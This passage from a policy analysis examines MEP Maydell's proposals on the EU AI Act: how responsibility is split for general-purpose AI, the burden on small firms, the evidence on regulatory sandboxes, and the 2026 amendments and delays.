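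Maydell's claim to EuroTech that ITRE was first is right in a narrow sense, because the committee voted six months before the Council agreed its text. But Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council's negotiations, had put nearly the same exemption in a compromise text in November 2021. Maydell's recital says that the Act should not "otherwise" affect research but mentions no earlier exclusion, so the word is probably left over from the Slovenian recital, where an exclusion came first. ITRE still deserves credit for getting the exemption into Parliament's debate early.

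### Draft Article 28a: who answers for general-purpose AI?

Article 28a of Maydell's draft would have kept general-purpose AI outside the Act. Anyone who gave such a system a high-risk use, or built it into a high-risk product, would have become the provider and taken on all the duties. Most of this also came from Slovenia's text of November 2021, in some places word for word.

The rule fits badly with her concern for small firms. If the Sofia start-up built its CV tool on a large company's language model, the start-up would be responsible for the tool's accuracy, robustness and data, even though it had not trained the model and could not see how it was made. The large company would have to do little more than file an entry in a public database.

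Maydell argued that a provider cannot meet the high-risk requirements without knowing what a system is for. This is partly right, since only the start-up knows that its tool will rank job applicants. But meeting the requirements also takes knowledge that only the model's maker has about what data went into the model and where it tends to fail.

Maydell wrote that the burden should not "fall solely on SMEs and start-ups". She proposed that makers of general-purpose AI help their customers with technical expertise, while protecting trade secrets. The article uses the word "shall", which sounds like a duty, but she wrote in her justification that she "does not go as far as to mandate such an exchange". This was the weakest part of her draft for small firms, because a large model developer has little reason to volunteer help to an eight-person company with little bargaining power and little to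 offer in return.

ITRE's opinion has no Article 28a. Parliament's 2023 text used that number for a rule against unfair contract terms imposed on SMEs and start-ups, but the final Act left the rule out. By July 2023 Maydell was defending Parliament's new rules for generative AI and foundation models, and told EuroTech that they struck the balance well.

The Act kept her basic division of responsibility, so the start-up would still be the provider of its CV tool. But the model's maker must now help. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build on them, with an exception for many open-source models. Article 25 requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

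The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) strengthened this further. If someone else turns a company's AI system into a high-risk one, the company must now, where relevant, hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The separate duty to sign a written agreement has no such exemption and now expressly covers AI models. Companies that break either rule risk a fine.

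### The extension to small mid-caps

The 2026 law also extended some of the relief to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The legislators reasoned that these firms face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that a growing company should not suddenly have to follow the rules for large ones. Maydell had made a similar argument about medium-sized firms in 2022, but had not asked for help for larger ones. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* confusingly describes the change as extending SME exemptions to "small and medium-sized enterprises".

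Kiorri reported in *The EU simplified its toughest AI law* that SMEs and small mid-caps would benefit from simpler documentation, later deadlines and broader access to sandboxes. Small mid-caps can use the simplified documentation form and have priority in any sandbox the AI Office sets up, and their quality management duties must be proportionate to their size. But the law did not amend Article 62, so they have no priority in national sandboxes and no right to lower assessment fees. Article 63 does not cover them either.

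Small mid-caps are also only partly protected from large fines. One with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of at most €3 million for breaking the high-risk rules, instead of €15 million. If it uses a banned practice, the maximum is €35 million, the same as for a large company with that turnover.

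## Whether these measures help small firms

In April 2022, a month after her draft, Maydell complained in *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence?* (Maydell, 2022) that the Commission's proposal did too little to help companies compete "in return for the many obligations expected from them". She thought the problem was worst for start-ups and SMEs, and that it undermined the law's legitimacy.

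Maydell's case depends on four claims. She argues that the Act burdens small firms more than large ones. She also argues that sandboxes ease that burden and, as she told MLex in a 2023 interview, bring products to market sooner. In her draft, she argued that without EU coordination, national sandboxes will fragment the market and let firms choose the most lenient regulator. Finally, she claims that governments can give all this help without weakening the protection of the public, which she called "our main goal" in the article.

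### The burden on small firms

Hacker, Kilian and Costas based *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025) on 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop, all held in September and October 2025. They spoke to civil society groups and to companies of different sizes in fields such as banking, health care and manufacturing.

Their interviewees said that the Act placed a disproportionate burden on SMEs, which have no legal department to handle the work. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology firm Zana Technologies, said that a start-up making a high-risk product has to hire a regulatory officer as early as it hires a chief technology officer. In an eight-person company, one of the eight salaries would then go to regulatory work. Some interviewees had also seen customers move to large suppliers because they assumed that a big company's product was more likely to comply. A small firm could therefore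 lose sales because of the Act even if its product met every requirement.

This evidence is useful but limited. The researchers chose participants to cover a range of views, so the sample cannot show how common a problem is. They also did not measure anyone's costs. The duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so participants were describing their preparations and fears.

Hacker and colleagues also concluded that companies struggled most with the overlap between the AI Act and other laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and financial services, rather than with the Act itself. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with a check that German banking rules already required. If this is typical, easing the AI Act alone will help many small firms less than they hope.

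The Commission has responded to complaints about the burden by saying that few firms bear it. Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, answered on its behalf that the vast majority of AI systems are not subject to the Act's main obligations, and that many high-risk systems need only a self-assessment.

She is right about most systems, but a firm still has to find out which tier its system is in. Sejal Tolksdorf of the consultancy Regulatory Pathfinder told the researchers that this question affected a product's budget, timetable and sales. Some companies were avoiding high-risk systems altogether, even when they lost business as a result. A large company can drop one risky product and rely on its others, whereas a start-up may have only one. So Maydell's claim holds for the minority of small firms that build high-risk systems, which are the firms she was mainly trying to help.

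### What sandboxes have achieved so far

Most of the evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in successive groups. In a 2024 article, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors used this staggered entry to compare firms that had joined with firms that had not. Those that joined raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

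Supporters of the AI Act's sandboxes point to the British example, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* in The Regulatory Review. The British result is encouraging, but there are several reasons not to expect the same from the AI Act. The FCA chose which firms to admit, so some of the difference may reflect its skill in picking good ones. Investors may also have treated admission as a recommendation. More importantly, many financial firms cannot trade without the FCA's authorisation, so early contact with it removes a large uncertainty. The Sofia start-up, however, needs no licence to sell its CV-ranking tool, and its sandbox cannot waive the rules or certify the result.

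Raising capital is also different from reaching the market quickly, which is what Maydell promised. Ahern notes that little empirical research exists on whether sandboxes work, and that policymakers gave the World Bank mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

Spain's is the only sandbox built for the AI Act with any track record. It received 44 applications in its first call, chose 12 projects and began testing in April 2025. The 12 included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system and a system that transcribes emergency calls. One project checks job applications against the requirements of a post, much like the Sofia start-up's tool. Spain's data protection and medicines agencies also take part, which makes sense if overlapping laws are the main obstacle.

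Spain does not appear to have published figures on whether the 12 participants complied more cheaply or sold their products sooner. Its AI agency did publish compliance guidelines based on the pilot in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. These may be more useful than the sandbox places, because the applicants behind the 32 rejected projects can use them too.

The small number of places seriously limits how many firms sandboxes can help. If all 27 member states ran a sandbox of Spain's size, they would have room for 324 projects per round. Virkkunen said that more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs had delivered over 20,000 services to SMEs. Many of those services had little to do with the AI Act, and few can have been as thorough as months of supervised testing. But the comparison supports Ahern's point, taken from the World Bank, that sandboxes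 use a lot of resources to help a few firms, while hubs can help far more.

Small firms may also lack the staff to take part. Entry is free for them, but someone has to write the application, agree the plan, run the tests and answer the authority's questions. If one engineer at the Sofia start-up spent half the week on this, the company would lose a sixteenth of its working time while the plan lasted. The Regulatory Review reports doubts that smaller firms have the legal expertise to get through the process. In her 2022 article, Maydell called the proposed sandboxes "too cumbersome", without saying which part she meant. The final Act added much more procedure, including an exit report.

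On the other hand, small firms have the worst alternatives to a sandbox. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence that large companies feel able to rely on lawyers and their own testing, and might see a sandbox as a delay. A start-up that applied technical standards without help would need expertise it may not have. Even so, it might hesitate to show its algorithms to an authority that also deals with its competitors, or to let a regulator discover how far it is from complying.

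Ahern cites the OECD's view that sandboxes suit products that are nearly ready for sale. A start-up still working out whether its idea is feasible would be better off in a laboratory or an ordinary testing facility.

Sandboxes probably help many of the firms they admit, mainly by giving them answers from the regulator when they could not afford to pay for advice. There is no good evidence yet that sandboxes get AI products to market faster, and they are too small to ease the burden on small firms in general.

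### Is it fair to put small firms first?

Some critics think the Act favours small firms too much. While it was still a draft, Grady argued in *EU's AI Regulatory Sandboxes Need Fixing*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that it was unfair to give firms priority based on their size. He said that if the aim is to develop AI in Europe, it should not matter whether a good idea comes from a large company or a small one. He also wanted sandboxes to admit foreign companies and authorities to be able to waive some rules, including the conformity assessment.

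The draft gave small businesses priority in sandboxes but still allowed other firms to take part, so Grady overstated his case when he wrote that it restricted sandboxes to small businesses. But with 12 places for 44 applications, priority could shut large companies out in practice. That would also hurt the public, because authorities are supposed to learn from sandboxes, and a large company's hiring tool may affect many more job applicants than a start-up's.

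Still, the case for giving small firms priority is stronger. A sandbox under the Act is partly meant to explain the law, so a place is worth more to a firm that cannot pay for that explanation than to a large company that can. Grady's point about incentives is better. He wrote that without any relief from the rules, the sandbox offered firms little and added strict oversight. The later protection from fines only partly addresses this objection.

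### One sandbox running out of 27

In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. The most detailed survey of national plans is older. Ahern sorted the countries by what they had made public by June 2025:

| Stage in June 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Running | Spain |
| Actively preparing | Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland |
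| Intentions declared | Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| No detailed public plans | Germany, France, Italy, Romania, Belgium, Portugal, Sweden, Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark, Slovakia, Ireland, Slovenia, Estonia, Cyprus, Malta |

Her groups add up to 26 countries because Greece is missing. Some countries in the last row had relevant experience. Malta, for example, has run a sandbox for testing technology since 2022, and the French and Danish data protection authorities have run sandboxes on AI and privacy. Bulgaria, Maydell's own country, is also in the last row, so it had no detailed plan for the Sofia start-up to look up.

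The deadline for opening a sandbox is now 2 August 2027, so no country is formally late, but a sandbox opened that day would give firms only four months before the duties for hiring tools begin. If a start-up applied immediately, the authority took the full three months to decide, and testing lasted six months, the start-up would finish about five months after the duties began. During those five months, it would have to comply without the exit report or keep its product off the market.

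Only one sandbox is running, so Maydell's claim that 27 of them would fragment the market is still a prediction, though many specialists share it. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, warn that authorities may lack the staff, expertise and infrastructure to give good guidance or admit many projects. They also expect firms to look for lenient authorities if the rules differ.

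The national plans differ. Spain has given the job to a dedicated AI agency, Finland has chosen its transport and communications agency, and Czechia its standards agency. Ahern fears that such bodies will interpret the Act differently and that firms will exploit the differences.

No sandbox can waive the Act's requirements, so the benefit of shopping around is less obvious, but it is most likely more lenient guidance. A firm that follows an authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines, and the Commission's rules are supposed to give participation the same legal effect across the EU, so a lenient authority's exit report would carry as much weight in Germany as a strict one's. Mutual recognition helps small firms that want to sell abroad, but it makes common standards for sandboxes much more important.

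Maydell was therefore right that the EU needed to coordinate. It is less clear that the Commission should have run the programme. It has been slow to adopt its common rules for sandboxes, and Maydell herself later criticised it for late guidance. A programme that depended on the Commission at every phase might have delayed even Spain.

Ahern wants the Commission and the AI Board to guide the national sandboxes, but does not call for a central one. She notes that some competition between the national sandboxes could be healthy. Longo and colleagues prefer sandboxes run jointly by several countries, which could share staff and give firms a single place to apply. Their conditions include reserving a share of places for each country and providing documents in English as well as the national languages. Joint sandboxes seem the most promising version of Maydell's idea, especially for small countries,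 but Ahern found no sign in 2025 that any government was pursuing them, and there are few successful examples in finance to copy.

### Whether support weakens protection

Most of the Act's help for small firms does not weaken protections for the public. Training, templates and answers to questions make small firms more likely to comply. Sandboxes are harder to judge because the authority both supervises and helps the firm.

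The legal safeguards are fairly strong. The requirements still apply, the authority can stop a dangerous test, and a firm remains liable for harm to others. Critics' main fear is that firms will use their time in a sandbox to make products look safer than they are, a practice Ahern discusses as "risk-washing". The Regulatory Review reports a similar criticism of the British sandbox, that it created a façade of legitimacy without dealing properly with wider risks.

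The final Act reduces this danger by not presuming that a system complies when it leaves the sandbox. But authorities could revive some of the problem by how they describe their work. Ahern quotes a description of Luxembourg's planned sandbox as offering "an assurance of compliance", while notified bodies "provide the stamp". That division makes sense for a medical device, but no notified body checks a hiring tool, which the provider assesses alone. Customers might well mistake the sandbox's assurance for a notified body's approval.

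This conflicts with the wish to make sandboxes attractive. Some scholars still want exit reports to lead to a simpler assessment. The more legal weight a report carries, the more harm a careless or understaffed authority can do. The Act's compromise, which speeds up later checks without replacing them, is about right while most authorities have no experience. Self-assessment has the same weakness, because a provider that skips the sandbox can also do the minimum needed to meet a technical standard and present its product as safe.

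Delays and exemptions are a different kind of help because they reduce protection. Software that wrongly rejects a job applicant does the same harm whether a small or a large company made it. Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that postponing the high-risk duties could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the Act, because the law does not apply retroactively. In general, a system already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if its design later changes significantly. The start-up could sell its tool in November 2027 and, if it left the design largely unchanged, avoid requirements that a competitor entering the market a month later would face.

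Maydell's last claim therefore holds for guidance and carefully run sandboxes, but not for every measure that politicians have since defended as help for business.

### Maydell's later verdict

Soon after Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Maydell told Nover in the GZERO Media interview *How to govern the unknown* that she had fought hard for innovation but that "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". She said the guidance companies received in the following months would be key to the law's success. She also wanted the EU to turn from making digital laws to implementing them well, with less red tape and less friction between laws. Eighteen months later, the companies that Hacker and colleagues interviewed were complaining about friction between laws.

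She was later more critical. In an interview with the Bulgarian news agency BTA, *Bulgaria Has Everything to Start Creating AI models for Businesses*, she said that the Commission had not provided "sufficient and timely guidance" and that this had caused significant dissatisfaction. She said that more and more people believed the law was meant to stop AI development in Europe, when the intention had been the opposite.

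The interview almost certainly dates from the second half of 2025. BTA places Parliament's March 2024 vote in the previous year and says companies including SAP and Mistral AI called for a halt to the law "a few months ago", which they did in July 2025. Maydell probably spoke before the Commission proposed the delay that November, since she still said a postponement was to be expected.

She blamed member states as well as the Commission. She said that only two or three member states had passed the necessary national laws and many had not designated their supervisory authorities. Companies were asking every day for at least a partial delay, she said. She agreed with the Commission that systems in the lower-risk categories faced much lighter requirements, so most firms that wanted to use AI to work more efficiently had little to fear.

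BTA does not quote her as asking for a delay, but the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists her among those who backed Parliament's position on the amending law in March 2026. That position postponed the high-risk duties so that standards and guidance would be ready first, which fits what she had told BTA.

Her individual vote on the final text in June is harder to establish. According to figures based on the European Parliament's records, 167 EPP members voted in favour, one abstained and 16 did not vote, so she did not vote against it. She does not appear to have made a prominent public statement on the law, and her March vote does not necessarily mean she approved of every later change.

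Critics who wanted more relief were disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said that Brussels had only given itself more time. This is a little harsh with regard to small firms, since the law also let all SMEs use a simpler quality management system. The ECR Group, a rival on the right with an obvious reason to criticise Maydell's EPP, accused it in *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* of talking about lighter burdens and then failing to vote for them.

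The delay also hurts some small firms. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment company Empion told Hacker and colleagues in 2025 that firms that took the law seriously were at a clear disadvantage, because they were spending heavily on compliance while others ignored it. Postponing the duties by 16 months gives late firms more time but does not compensate a start-up that had already hired its regulatory officer.
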